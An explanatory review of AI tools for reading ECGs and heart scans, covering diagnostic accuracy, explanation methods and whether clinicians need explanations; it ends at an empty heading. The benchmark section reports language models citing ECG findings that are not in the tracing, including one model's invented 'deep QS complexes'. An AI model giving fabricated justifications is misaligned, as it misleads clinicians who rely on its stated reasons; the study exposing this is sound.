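For the breathless patient, the doctor already has a reason to investigate, with or without AI. NICE, which issues clinical guidelines for the health service in England, recommends a history, an examination and a blood test for NT-proBNP, a substance that the heart releases under strain. If heart failure is suspected and the level is above 2,000 nanograms per litre, the patient should see a specialist and have an echocardiogram within two weeks. Between 400 and 2,000, the limit is six weeks. Below 400, the doctor should look for other causes and consult a heart failure specialist if the suspicion remains.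 (Someone who is acutely ill needs emergency care instead.)

The AI-ECG flag probably matters most when NT-proBNP is low, because obesity and several common heart drugs reduce NT-proBNP and can make a low level misleading. AI-ECG also seems to be better than the blood test at detecting low ejection fraction. In one study that Elhassan and colleagues review, researchers gave both tests to the same breathless patients. When one patient with low ejection fraction and one without were picked at random, AI-ECG ranked the patient with low ejection fraction higher 89% of the time, compared with 80% for the blood test. A doctor who sees a flag and a low NT-proBNP therefore still has good reason to ask for an echocardiogram.

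A correct flag may not explain why the patient is breathless, because someone with a stable weak heart can be breathless from a lung infection. The absence of a flag should not end the investigation either, because acute heart failure can occur with a normal ejection fraction. In the example, about 4% of the unflagged patients in the breathless group have a weak heart, and others have heart failure that the software was not designed to find. An emergency doctor most wants to know whether the patient has acute heart failure, but Elhassan and colleagues found no study that compared AI-ECG and NT-proBNP against an expert panel's diagnosis of it.

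The well woman needs a different approach, because the flag is the only reason to suspect anything. Her doctor should first look for facts that would move her out of the 2% group. She may have had chemotherapy that can damage the heart, or she may have stopped climbing stairs without thinking of it as a symptom. Her records may also contain a recent echocardiogram that makes another one unnecessary. If the doctor finds none of these, a 10% chance of a treatable condition justifies offering her an echocardiogram, but not starting heart failure drugs before the result. The doctor also has to explain that 10% in words she can use.

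In EAGLE, the clinician received an email suggesting that they consider an echocardiogram. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, further emails followed if the clinician neither ordered one nor gave a reason for not ordering it. This design is sensible because clinicians have to interpret the flag to write down a reason, but it could also push busy clinicians to order the scan just to stop the emails.

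Doctors will probably face this decision more often. The European Society of Cardiology's 2026 heart failure guidelines introduce a framework based on stages of disease to strengthen prevention and early detection, according to its *Guidelines and Scientific Documents* page.

### When cardiologists and software read the same scans

Images give a cardiologist more information than an ECG flag does. PROTEUS, a large British trial, tested an AI program called EchoGo Pro on stress echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart at rest and then during exercise or under a drug that makes the heart work harder. If part of the heart wall moves poorly under stress, a narrowed artery may be reducing its blood supply. The trial randomized patients with suspected coronary artery disease (narrowing of the arteries that feed the heart) to have their scans read with or without a report from the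 program. *PROTEUS* (2024) reports that decisions with AI did not meet the trial's test for being no worse than decisions without it, although AI may have helped in centres that do few of these scans.

Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, analyzed 854 patients from the AI group.

| Cardiologist's reading | Software: high risk | Software: low risk | Software: scan rejected |
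|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 77 | 38 |
| Negative | 36 | 474 | 181 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The cardiologist and the software agreed on 512 scans and disagreed on 113, and the software rejected 222 for poor image quality. Mahdavi and colleagues report 60% agreement (512 of 854), but that total includes the rejected scans, which the software did not rate. Without them, agreement is 81%, or 82% after also excluding the seven scans that the software rated low risk and the cardiologist found inconclusive.

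The 60% is closer to what a clinic would experience, since a quarter of its scans would come back without an AI result. The 82% describes how often the two agree when both give an answer. ECG results also depend on how unprocessed tests are counted. When Carter and colleagues counted every ECG the software could not process as an error, its sensitivity fell from 84.5% to 76.5% and its specificity from 83.6% to 72.7%.

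Even 82% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because 474 of the 512 agreements were on negative scans. If the cardiologists and the software had each kept their totals of positive and negative results but assigned them to scans at random, they would still have agreed about 74% of the time. Of the 151 scans that at least one of them called positive, they agreed on only 38, or a quarter. Some of the disagreement may be because the cardiologists looked for abnormal movement under stress, while the software estimated whether an artery was at least 70% narrowed.

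Disagreement was more common in sicker patients. The rate was 18% overall, but 22% in patients with high blood pressure, 26% in those with diabetes and 28% in those already known to have coronary artery disease. Mahdavi and colleagues attribute this to the software analyzing only images, while the cardiologist also knows the patient's history. That is plausible, but sicker patients probably also have more positive scans, on which the software and cardiologist disagreed most. A cardiologist who knows that a patient has diseased arteries may also be quicker to see a fault in the heart wall, so knowing the history can cause errors as well as prevent them. The comparisons also take one condition at a time, so they cannot separate the effect of diabetes from that of the heart disease that often comes with it.

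None of these figures show who was right. The ESC puts the accuracy of stress echocardiography at 60% to 94%, depending on the reader's expertise and the image quality, so the cardiologist's reading is not a reliable standard. Cardiologists could still add information when the software rejected a scan. They reached a conclusion on 219 of the 222 rejected scans and called 38 of them positive. The software left men and people with a family history of coronary disease without a result more often than other patients.

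Mahdavi and colleagues also surveyed 61 UK consultant cardiologists about AI tools in general. The cardiologists said disagreements arose mainly because AI leaves out the patient's history, other illnesses and the wider clinical picture. If AI contradicted them, most said they would order more tests, ask a colleague or go back through the records. When they had found disease and AI had not, they wanted to be 69% confident, on average, before standing by their diagnosis and doing nothing further. When AI had found disease and they had not, they wanted to be 65% confident. Cardiologists may act differently in a busy clinic than they say they would in a questionnaire.

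### How far an AI result resembles a blood test

The Stockholm physician told Allgårdh and colleagues that AI-ECG should work like a laboratory result. The comparison is reasonable, because blood tests need interpretation too. Obesity and some drugs lower NT-proBNP, while kidney disease, lung disease and sepsis can raise it. NICE also warns that digoxin, a heart drug, can be toxic even when its blood level is within the recommended range.

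Another Stockholm physician would accept only some AI results in this way. This physician thought an answer alone might be enough for some purposes, as with CRP, a blood marker of inflammation, but wanted more solid evidence than an AI suggestion for atrial fibrillation. This makes sense, because atrial fibrillation is visible on the tracing and clinicians have little reason to take it on trust.

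The comparison is weaker for what the doctor receives. A laboratory reports an amount, which guides the response. The NICE guideline, for example, sets different degrees of urgency for an NT-proBNP of 500 and one of 5,000. The low-ejection-fraction software also calculates a score, but the doctor never sees it because, as Carter and colleagues explain, the US regulation for this type of device currently restricts the output to categories such as yes or no.

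Doctors also know roughly what can distort a familiar blood test, and in which direction, but no one has a similar list for AI-ECG. Carter and colleagues found that their software did worse in patients who had had a heart attack, but they could not fully explain why. A doctor whose patient has an unusual combination of drugs and illnesses therefore has to guess whether it might have distorted the result.

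AI-ECG products are also less standardized than NT-proBNP blood tests. Elhassan and colleagues found that the NT-proBNP studies used clearly stated cut-offs, while only three of seven AI-ECG studies gave a numerical one. The AI-ECG models were trained to detect four different things, including low ejection fraction, heart failure itself and whether the heart or the lungs were causing the breathlessness, so a positive result does not mean the same thing from one product to the next. The problem is milder with blood tests. In one comparison, one manufacturer's NT-proBNP readings were about 25% higher than a competitor's, which led to minor diagnostic differences in one patient in seven.

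The FDA has approved a plan that lets Anumana update its algorithm without a new application, as long as each version does at least as well overall on sensitivity and specificity and the company informs users. Even an update that is better on average can change an individual patient's result, so a doctor who compares this year's result with last year's needs to know whether the same version produced both.

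### Whether context stays a human advantage

Cardiologists say that AI lacks context because the products they are describing analyze only an ECG or a scan. Developers can add the rest of the record, as Mahdavi and colleagues recommend. Elhassan and colleagues describe a Korean model that already combines ECG features with clinical data to identify acute heart failure, and a tool called CoDE-HF that combines the NT-proBNP level with routine clinical information. In data from 10,369 patients, CoDE-HF's probabilities matched what happened to patients better than any fixed cut-off did. Among patients with no earlier heart failure, it put 40.3% in a low-probability group, and 98.6% of that group did not have acute heart failure. Software should be better at combining a test result with a patient's risk factors than a doctor who estimates in their head, because the task is a calculation.

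The EAGLE trial also gives a reason to doubt how much doctors' knowledge of their patients adds. The software scored every ECG, but only half of the clinicians' teams saw the results. According to Thao and colleagues, doctors who saw them ordered echocardiograms for 50% of high-risk patients, compared with 38% among doctors who did not. In both groups, about 22% of the patients scanned had a low ejection fraction. If doctors had already been picking out these patients from symptoms and history, the extra scans should have lowered that share. The numbers are small, and doctors order echocardiograms for many reasons, but the flag seems to have identified patients whom doctors had missed.

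Doctors have a more lasting advantage in being able to find out things that are not in the record. The woman's doctor can ask whether she gets breathless on the stairs, notice swollen ankles or discover that the "previous heart attack" in her notes was another patient's. Clinics could also use software to ask her some of these questions, so even this advantage depends partly on how they choose to work.

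As models use more of the patient's record, doctors will have to be careful not to count the same facts twice. If a model that uses only the ECG flags a patient who has had a heart attack, the doctor should raise the estimated probability to account for that history. If the model has already included the heart attack in its calculation, raising the probability again makes the estimate too high. To avoid this, the doctor needs to know which facts the model used.

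## Methods for explaining an AI output to a clinician

A doctor may know what data a model used without knowing how the model used it. The woman's flag before her operation came from her ECG alone, and her doctor can estimate that it has about a 10% chance of being right, but can't tell why the model flagged her ECG and not similar-looking ones. The developers can't look up the reason, because most AI-ECG models are neural networks, which turn thousands of voltages into one score through layers of simple calculations. Training sets the numbers in those calculations, called weights, and a single weight rarely has any medical meaning. Researchers have therefore developed methods that try to describe what a network did in terms a clinician can use.

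### What counts as an explanation

There is no generally agreed technical definition of explainable AI. *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* (Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues, 2025) quotes a working definition in which an explanation is the set of features that contributed to a particular decision, provided people can understand them. "The heartbeats are irregular" would qualify, but a printout of every weight in the network would not, because people couldn't make sense of it even though it describes the model completely.

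*Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) defines an interpretable explanation as one that is clear and no more complex than necessary. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. A faithful explanation must be sound, meaning that it describes the model's actual process, and complete, meaning that it contains enough information to work out the output. A printout of the model's weights has perfect fidelity but almost no interpretability. A neat heatmap of the wrong part of the ECG is easy to understand but has low fidelity, which is more dangerous because the clinician has no reason to suspect it. Robustness is how stable an explanation is when the input changes slightly, for example when a little electrical noise enters the recording.

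Some explanations describe how a model behaves in general, while others describe why it gave one patient a particular result. *Associations Between Echocardiographic Traits and AI–ECG Predictions of Heart Failure* (Stenhede, Orstad and colleagues, 2026) provides a general explanation. The study compared an AI-ECG model's heart failure scores with ultrasound measurements in 8,147 patients at a Norwegian hospital who had an ECG and an echocardiogram within three days of each other. The score had a correlation of 0.57 with poor lengthwise shortening of the heart muscle and −0.45 with ejection fraction, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The correlation with ejection fraction was weaker in women (−0.39) than in men (−0.49).

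A cardiologist can conclude that the scores are related to how the heart pumps, and that they correlate less strongly with ejection fraction in women. But correlations of this size allow many exceptions, so they can't explain why the software flagged a particular woman. They also don't show which part of the ECG the scores depend on.

### Marking the part of the ECG that mattered

Each heartbeat on an ECG normally has a small bump called the P wave, a tall spike called the QRS complex and a broader bump called the T wave. An attribution map colours the parts of this pattern that are supposed to have influenced the AI's output.

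A computer stores an ECG as a list of voltages, with 5,000 per lead for a ten-second recording sampled 500 times a second. A gradient-based method runs the ECG through the model to obtain a score, then calculates, for each voltage, how much the score would change if that voltage rose very slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. The software colours the points with the largest gradients most strongly to produce a saliency map, the simplest kind of attribution map.

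Other methods modify this recipe:

- SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the ECG and averages their maps.
- Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the voltage at that point.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a reference signal, often a flat line, and adds up the gradients as the signal gradually turns into the patient's ECG.
- GradCAM works from a deeper layer of the network, where the model has already combined neighbouring points, so its maps are coarser.

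Jang and Jo (2026), in *ExECG*, applied six such methods to one ECG and a model that detects atrial fibrillation. Four of them highlighted the P-wave region, which makes medical sense because P waves are often missing in atrial fibrillation. The other two highlighted different parts of the signal. Jang and Jo, who work for a company that develops medical AI, take the agreement among the four as a sign that the model relies on the P wave. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods overlap. SmoothGrad is an average of saliency maps and Guided GradCAM is partly GradCAM, so the four are closer to two independent methods.

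Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players according to what each contributed. On an ECG, the players are pieces of the signal. The software hides pieces in different combinations, records the model's score each time and works out how much each piece adds on average. Suppose a model gives these scores for atrial fibrillation:

| Parts of the ECG shown | Score |
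|---|---|
| Neither P-wave regions nor QRS complexes | 0.10 |
| P-wave regions only | 0.40 |
| QRS complexes only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The P-wave regions add 0.30 if they come first (0.40 − 0.10) and 0.40 if they come second (0.90 − 0.50), so their Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.45 for the QRS complexes. The main attraction of the method is that the two values add up to the full rise of 0.80, from 0.10 to 0.90.

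Twenty pieces can be combined in more than a million ways, so the software can test only a sample of the combinations. Hiding a piece also means replacing it with something else, such as a flat line. The model's training data probably included no real ECGs with a flat stretch in the middle of a beat, so its score for one may not be meaningful.

### Changing the ECG and watching the score

A counterfactual ECG shows how the patient's recording would have to differ for the model to produce a different result. To make one, developers need a generator, a second network that can produce realistic ECGs. The generator first reproduces the patient's recording. The software then adjusts the generator's settings until the diagnostic model's score reaches a chosen target, and overlays the new ECG on the original for comparison.

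In an example from Jang and Jo, altering the ECG raised the model's predicted probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.0005 to 0.7712. The P waves shrank and the beats became irregular, as a cardiologist would expect, but the wave heights also began to vary in a way that atrial fibrillation does not explain. A reader can't easily tell whether the model responds to that variation or the generator introduced it by accident.

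If software flagged a woman's ECG before an operation, a counterfactual explanation would show a version of the ECG that the software would not have flagged. If the only difference were taller T waves, her doctor would know to examine the T waves. Because only the ECG is changed, the comparison would show what affects the software's output but not what is wrong with her heart.

A variational autoencoder describes a heartbeat with a small number of adjustable features. Patlatzoglou and colleagues first combined the beats in each recording into one typical beat, which consisted of 4,096 numbers (512 points in each of eight leads). The encoder compressed these numbers into 80 features, and the decoder redrew the beat from those features. Training rewarded redrawn beats that matched the originals and penalized feature values that departed from a simple bell-shaped distribution, which encourages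 the features to vary smoothly and separately. With more than three million ECGs from the United States and Brazil, the typical error in the redrawn beats fell to 0.006 millivolts.

When a model redraws an ECG beat from 80 features, a researcher can vary one feature, hold the other 79 fixed, and see how the beat changes. Changing one feature might widen the QRS complex, for example, and changing another might flatten the T wave. If a simple formula then predicts a patient's risk by adding up the weighted features, anyone can see how much each one contributed to the prediction.

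The team also used a method called SCAN, which can predict risk from a beat and draw the changes in the beat that go with higher risk. For death within five years, these included wider QRS complexes, flattened or inverted T waves and missing P waves, all of which doctors already associate with disease. The drawings describe the model in general, so a particular high-risk patient may have none of these changes.

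### Putting the explanation into medical terms

Concept-based methods are meant to connect a model's internal calculations with ideas clinicians already use. In the version Jang and Jo demonstrate, a researcher collects ECGs that show a concept, such as a slow heart rate, and others that don't. The software records the model's internal values for both groups and finds the direction that separates them. It then tests how often moving the internal values in that direction would raise the model's score. Chance alone would produce a result near 0.5.

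For the atrial fibrillation model, the score for the concept "atrial fibrillation" stayed well above 0.5, while the scores for slow heart rate and abnormal T waves stayed close to 0.5. This is reassuring but not very informative, since a model that detects atrial fibrillation ought to respond to atrial fibrillation. "Missing P waves" and "irregular beats" would be more useful concepts to test.

*CADENCE* (Duan, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find concepts without choosing them in advance. The team trained a second network to break down the internal values of a large ECG model into 8,192 components, only a few of which are active at any moment. They then checked which components went with which diagnoses and wave shapes. A language model described each suitable component based on the ECG segments that activated it most, and the team tested each description by using it to predict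 the component's activity on other ECGs.

A concept bottleneck goes further and forces the prediction to pass through named quantities. Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, built one for echocardiograms. Their model estimated the volume of the left ventricle when full and after it had contracted, and calculated the ejection fraction from the two:

ejection fraction = (full volume − remaining volume) ÷ full volume

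The average error was 6.89 percentage points, slightly lower than the 7.13 of a model that estimated ejection fraction directly. But the estimated volumes had no physical scale. Volumes of 120 and 60 millilitres give an ejection fraction of 50%, and so do 12 and 6, so a model trained only on ejection fraction can't learn which pair is correct. A cardiologist who saw the label "volume" would naturally take the number for a real volume. The explanation is faithful in the sense that the model does calculate ejection fraction from these numbers, but it is wrong to label them as volumes.

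Written rationales most resemble the explanation a colleague would give. A language model that accepts images or signals receives the ECG and writes a diagnosis with reasons. Those reasons may have little to do with the recording, partly because of how developers train such models. Oh, Chung and colleagues (2026) point out in *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* that the training explanations often come from another language model that received the diagnosis but never the ECG signal. The new model can therefore learn which reasons usually accompany a diagnosis without learning to find them in an ECG.

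Some developers try to tie the text more closely to the evidence. *ECG-R1* (2026) presents a model trained on texts that start from measured ECG features and textbook thresholds. *Enhancing Explainable Cardiac Diagnosis with Guide-Grounded Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes a system that puts a condensed guide to ECG interpretation into every prompt. A guide can give a model the signs to look for, but the model must also be able to detect them in the ECG.

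### Six levels of explainability

Arends and colleagues propose a scale for how much an explanation of an ECG result provides.

| Level | Name | What the clinician receives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explainability | A prediction alone | Atrial fibrillation: 97% |
| 1 | Localization | The part of the ECG that mattered | A heatmap over the P wave |
| 2 | Feature modulation | How a change in the ECG would change the prediction | Shortening the gap between P wave and QRS complex raises confidence in a normal rhythm |
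| 3 | Named features | A clinical term for the important part | ST elevation in lead V2 |
| 4 | Causal reasoning | Why the feature supports the diagnosis | ST elevation in some leads with opposite changes in others suggests a heart attack |
| 5 | Expert-level explanation | Features combined with history and medical evidence | ST elevation in a patient with a relevant history makes a lack of blood supply likely |

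The yes-or-no ECG flags in the earlier examples are at level 0 and don't even include the percentage. Attribution maps reach level 1. A map that marks the T wave doesn't show whether the wave's height, shape or timing mattered, and a clinician would draw different conclusions from each. Arends and colleagues see counterfactual ECGs as a possible route to levels 2 and 3.

The scale measures how much an explanation contains, not whether it is true. A language model can write a level 5 explanation of an ECG it has misread, and the text will probably be more persuasive than an accurate heatmap.

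### A test of 12 attribution methods

Attribution maps are common in ECG research, where papers often show a few attractive examples. Arends and colleagues instead tested 12 methods systematically on a dataset of 873,710 ECGs from a Dutch university hospital, each consisting of one typical beat. They used nearly all of the ECGs to train the models. Because the maps are slow to compute, they kept the evaluation sets small, with 1,351 ECGs in the final test set.

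The team trained models to recognize nine common ECG labels, including atrial fibrillation and a normal rhythm. It trained ten models for each label from different random starting weights, for a total of 90, and produced more than 1.5 million maps. The average AUC was above 0.95 for every label. AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

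| Experiment | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between methods | Compared maps of the same ECG from the same model | Low correlations between different families of methods; 0.34 to 0.96 among those that use a reference signal |
| Self-consistency | Compared one method's maps across the ten models for a label | Average correlations of 0.41 to 0.65 for most methods; 0.29 for Guided GradCAM and 0.82 for SmoothGrad |
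| Dependence on the model | Replaced the weights of one atrial fibrillation model with random numbers, layer by layer | Most maps lost nearly all correlation with the originals; Saliency, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation kept some |
| Finding what the model uses | Disturbed the 30% of the signal that each map ranked highest | AUC fell to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad, 0.65 for three other methods and 0.75 for most of the rest, but only to 0.92 for GradCAM |

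The low agreement between methods is partly to be expected, because they calculate different things. It is still a problem in a clinic, because the doctor would see only one heatmap, made with the method the manufacturer chose, and another method might have marked a different part of the same beat.

Low self-consistency may also arise because ten equally accurate models have learned to use different parts of the ECG, in which case all ten maps could be faithful. But each map would then reflect one training run more than the disease, and could mislead researchers who use it to look for new signs of illness. A manufacturer's update might also change an ECG's heatmap without changing its result.

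The randomization result is harder to excuse. Replacing the model's weights with random ones erases everything it has learned, so a faithful map should change beyond recognition. Only the ECG and the network's layout stay the same, so any remaining correlation between the original and new maps must come from them. But the team ran this test on only one model, so the finding may not hold for other labels.

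One test isn't enough to judge an explanation method. SmoothGrad was the most self-consistent method and the best at finding points the model needed, but its maps still correlated somewhat with the originals after the model's training was removed. A developer who ran only the most favourable test could present SmoothGrad as reliable.

All nine labels describe things that a cardiologist can see on the tracing, so an experienced reader could at least notice when a map marked an odd place. For a result that a reader can't check by eye, such as a low ejection fraction inferred from an ECG, no one knows which part of the tracing the map should mark.

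### Checking explanations against ECG guidelines

For conditions that doctors diagnose from the tracing, guidelines specify which part of the heartbeat to examine. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) used these guidelines to test 13 gradient-based explanation methods on models for four conditions. They combined the maps from many heartbeats and measured how much of the colouring fell in the specified part.

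For ischemia, a reduced blood supply to the heart muscle, an explanation should highlight the ST segment, the nearly flat stretch of the ECG between the QRS complex and the T wave. LRP-ε, a popular method that passes the score backwards through the network layer by layer, put only 4.6% of its weight there, compared with 38.1% for random colouring. For two conditions that change the QRS complex, LRP-ε put 97.0% and 93.9% of its weight in the right place.

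The difference comes from the height of the waves. Some methods, such as Gradient × Input, multiply a measure of influence by the voltage, and others have a similar effect because they compare the ECG with a reference signal. If two points have the same gradient, one at 1.5 millivolts gets fifteen times as much colour as one at 0.1 millivolts, so the map tends to highlight the tall waves whatever the disease. When the researchers kept only the sign of the voltage (positive or negative), the share on the ST segment rose from 4.6% to 63.8%.

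Nine of the 13 methods did worse than random colouring on at least one condition. A clinician who had seen a method work well on QRS problems would have had no reason to expect it to fail on ischemia.

This test measures plausibility, which is agreement with what a doctor expects, and a plausible map can still be unfaithful. A model might detect ischemia from the T wave, and a map that accurately marked the T wave would then lose points. SmoothGrad, the best method in the Dutch disturbance experiment, scored slightly below chance for ischemia on this test. But the maps with 4.6% and 63.8% on the ST segment came from the same model, so they can't both accurately describe how it works.

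Written rationales can be checked in a similar way. Oh and colleagues turned the criteria for 17 ECG diagnoses into chains of questions and applied them to more than 6,400 ECGs. For each finding, a language model had to choose the right criterion, decide whether the finding was present, locate or measure it on the tracing, and decide whether the evidence was sufficient for a diagnosis. The best model completed about 7% of the chains without a mistake. On a smaller set of ECGs, a general practitioner completed 51% to 56% and a specialist in internal medicine completed 71% to 76%.

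A single mistake anywhere in a chain counted as failure, which lowers the percentages, but the doctors were scored by the same rule. The clearest evidence that the models' reasoning barely depended on the ECG comes from tests in which the researchers withheld the recording or substituted one with a different diagnosis. In the three models tested this way, accuracy on the initial diagnosis fell to roughly that of a coin toss, so the models had been using the recording for that step. But their average progress through the steps of each finding remained at 72% to 91% of its earlier level.

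The version of *ECG-R1* with the most training, one of those three, gave the right initial diagnosis for 86% of ECGs in one dataset but completed 6% of the chains. Some of its failures came from an unfamiliar question format, but it also chose the correct range for a measurement only about a quarter of the time.

Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, tested rationales that multimodal models wrote freely. They separated perception (whether the findings are on the ECG) from deduction (whether the findings support the diagnosis). To check perception, an AI agent wrote code that measured the signal. It confirmed every finding in about 15% of the rationales from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model. The agent makes mistakes and confirmed every finding in only 67% of notes by cardiologists, so it is fairer to compare the models'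 results with 67% than with 100%.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a heart attack but justified it with "deep QS complexes", a recognized sign that was not in the tracing. A doctor who checked this explanation only against a textbook would have found it convincing. Across models and tasks, accuracy correlated at 0.70 with deduction but only 0.18 with perception, so how often a model diagnoses correctly is a poor guide to whether the findings it cites are in the tracing.

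Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, and current systems may do better. Still, *CardioBench* (2026) found that general language models performed worse on ECG interpretation than on its other cardiology tasks. The study of the guide-based system scored the system's reports partly by their similarity to reference texts and partly by another language model's ratings. Oh and colleagues object that a language model without access to the ECG can reward fluent medical writing but can't check whether the findings are real.

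A cardiologist can check an AI output about rhythm or other visible findings against the ECG. A rationale that names a finding, a lead and a measurement gives the reader something more specific to confirm or refute than a label alone, but it helps only if someone checks it.

### The cost of explainability

If explanations added after a model is built are unreliable, developers can build a model that is interpretable from the start. Patlatzoglou and colleagues measured how this affects predictive performance by training a series of increasingly interpretable models to predict age, sex and death within five years from the same ECGs.

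| Model | AUC for death | Average error for age, in years | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network, full ten seconds | 0.87 | 7.50 | 0.94 |
| Opaque network, one typical beat | 0.84 | 7.60 | 0.93 |
| Opaque network, beat redrawn by the autoencoder | 0.81 | 8.33 | 0.90 |
| Opaque network, 80 features | 0.81 | 8.38 | 0.91 |
| Weighted sum of the 80 features | 0.76 | 10.04 | 0.84 |
| SCAN, with individual and general explanations | 0.72 | 10.76 | 0.81 |

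For predicting death within five years, the AUC was 0.87 for the opaque network and 0.72 for SCAN. If each model compared random pairs of patients, one who died within five years and one who didn't, the opaque network would rank the wrong patient as higher risk 13% of the time and SCAN 28% of the time.

The losses have several causes. Reducing ten seconds to one beat removes the heart rate and any variation between beats, both of which matter for survival. The autoencoder then smooths away rare and subtle details of the beat's shape. A weighted sum can't use combinations of features, so it misses cases in which one feature is dangerous only when another is present. SCAN loses more because it needs each feature to represent one thing, and the 80 features are still partly mixed.

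Part of the accuracy loss comes from using a single beat. Developers could avoid this part by giving the heart rate back to the model as an extra feature, which every clinician would understand. Some of the accuracy may also be worth losing. The autoencoder removes faint signals from the patient's muscles, among other details, and a model might exploit these because of some peculiarity in one hospital's data. Training on the simpler signals seems to have made the model less fragile. The network trained on redrawn beats did about equally well on the originals, while the network trained on the originals did about 9% worse on redrawn ones.

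The study covered only three tasks, so it can't establish that every cardiac model has to lose accuracy in this way. Han and Kim's concept bottleneck lost no accuracy. Duan and colleagues also found no loss when they predicted diagnoses from their named components, with an AUC of 0.946 compared with 0.929 for the ordinary internal values. Their comparison was an easier test, though, because both models were simple formulas on top of the same large network, and neither was an opaque network trained from start to finish for the task. They also summarized each ECG differently for the two models, which could account for some of the difference.

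How much accuracy an interpretable model loses probably depends on whether clinicians already have terms for the information it needs. Ejection fraction is calculated from two volumes that cardiologists have measured for decades, so a model that predicts it from those volumes loses nothing. No similar list of measurements exists for predicting the risk of death from an ECG that looks normal, so an interpretable model has to leave out whatever its features can't express. Patlatzoglou and colleagues suggest that where accuracy matters most, developers should perhaps accept an opaque model and rely on rigorous testing instead.

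## Whether clinicians need an explanation and whether it helps them

Accepting an opaque model because it has tested well means doctors will act on its results without knowing how it produced them. One Stockholm physician told Allgårdh and colleagues that the stakes in healthcare are too high for this, and that doctors need to know which part of the ECG an algorithm used. Other doctors would settle for proof that the algorithm is accurate. The dispute is partly about ethics, but researchers can also measure whether doctors make better decisions when they see an explanation.

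### The argument for requiring explanations

The argument has three premises:

1. A doctor must be able to justify a medical decision to the patient and to colleagues.
2. If the decision rests on an AI output, the doctor can justify it only by knowing the reasons for that output.
3. Nobody can give the reasons for an opaque model's output.

It follows that doctors should not base care on opaque outputs.

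The first premise is hard to deny. If the woman flagged before her operation asks why she needs a heart ultrasound, telling her only that a computer flagged her is a poor answer. Patlatzoglou and colleagues describe justification and control as perhaps the most important purpose of explaining AI-ECG models, ahead of finding biases and discovering new signs of disease. The third premise is true of most AI-ECG models today, because the available methods explain only part of what a network did, and often unreliably.

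The second premise is the weak one, because "the reasons for an output" is ambiguous. It can mean how the model arrived at the flag, for example by responding to a flattened T wave, or the evidence that the flag is likely to be right, such as a test on thousands of patients. A doctor can have that evidence without knowing how the model works. The woman's doctor can tell her that about one in ten people like her with this flag has a weak heart, that the condition is treatable and that the ultrasound carries little risk. That is a decent justification for the scan, even though it doesn't explain how the model produced the flag.

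A defender of the argument could point out that test results justify a policy of scanning flagged people but don't show that this woman's flag deserves attention. The same limit applies to much of medicine. A doctor who treats high blood pressure usually can't say whether the patient would have had a stroke without treatment, only that treatment makes strokes less common in people like them.

### Reliability as an alternative

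Several writers hold that proven reliability is enough without an explanation. The philosopher Alex John London compares opaque software with drugs that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin, the usual example, for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they were right to do so because they could see that it worked. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma base trust in a result on the reliability of the process that produced it. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam add that current explanation methods are too weak to justify decisions about individual patients.

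Allgårdh and colleagues come close to this view when they discuss their interviews. They suggest that opacity alone may not be the ethical problem, since doctors already accept it in laboratory tests and scans. In their view, what matters is whether the result is well validated and clinically meaningful, comes with a statement of uncertainty, and has someone clearly responsible for it.

Doctors' reasoning isn't fully transparent either. One junior emergency doctor told Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues that experienced ECG readers rely partly on "instinct and gut". A cardiologist who senses that a tracing looks wrong may later give a reason that isn't what prompted the suspicion. Colleagues trust the cardiologist mostly because of a good record of past readings.

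The comparison with drugs has a limit, though. When doctors know how a drug works, they can use that knowledge to treat patients whom no trial included. For example, if the kidneys remove a drug from the body, a doctor can lower the dose for someone with failing kidneys. Nobody can reason this way about a network that infers ejection fraction from an ECG. Supporters of the reliability view can accept this, but then they should accept that an opaque tool needs testing in more kinds of patients than one whose workings are understood.

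### Bias, unusual patients and the ability to object

Critics of the reliability view worry that a model can be accurate on average and still perform worse for some groups. Shaulian and colleagues note that doctors may hesitate to act if they can't tell whether a model is using real signs of disease or peculiarities of its training data. Comparing a model's performance between groups is often a better way to find such faults than the explanations meant to expose them.

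Stenhede and colleagues ran their Norwegian heart failure model on 36,286 patients from a New York medical center. At similar ultrasound measurements, Black men generally received higher risk scores than other patients. Asian men with abnormal measurements received relatively low scores, although the data included only 561 Asian men. Explaining a single result could not have revealed these differences, because a doctor who sees one patient's score doesn't know what score another patient with similar measurements would have received. But the comparison doesn't show why the scores differ. The model might be overestimating risk in Black men, or it might be detecting disease that the chosen measurements miss. To find out, researchers would need to know more about what the model responds to.

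Unusual patients are a harder problem for the reliability view, because an AI's test results are averages across patients. Suppose a patient takes a drug that changes the T wave. If a faithful explanation showed that the AI's flag depended on the T wave, the doctor would have a reason to discount the flag. But a heatmap that wrongly marked the T wave would lead the doctor to dismiss a correct flag. Until explanations are more reliable, a doctor with an unusual patient is usually better off ordering another test.

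A doctor can challenge some AI results without knowing the model's reasons. If a doctor doubts a low-ejection-fraction flag, an echocardiogram will show whether the heart is weak. A prediction of death is harder to challenge without an explanation. The doctor can check that the ECG belongs to the right patient and that the recording is clean, but no test can show that the prediction is wrong while it still matters. If a hospital used such a prediction to refuse someone an operation, the patient could reasonably demand more justification than the model's average accuracy.

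### A trial of unexplained mortality alerts

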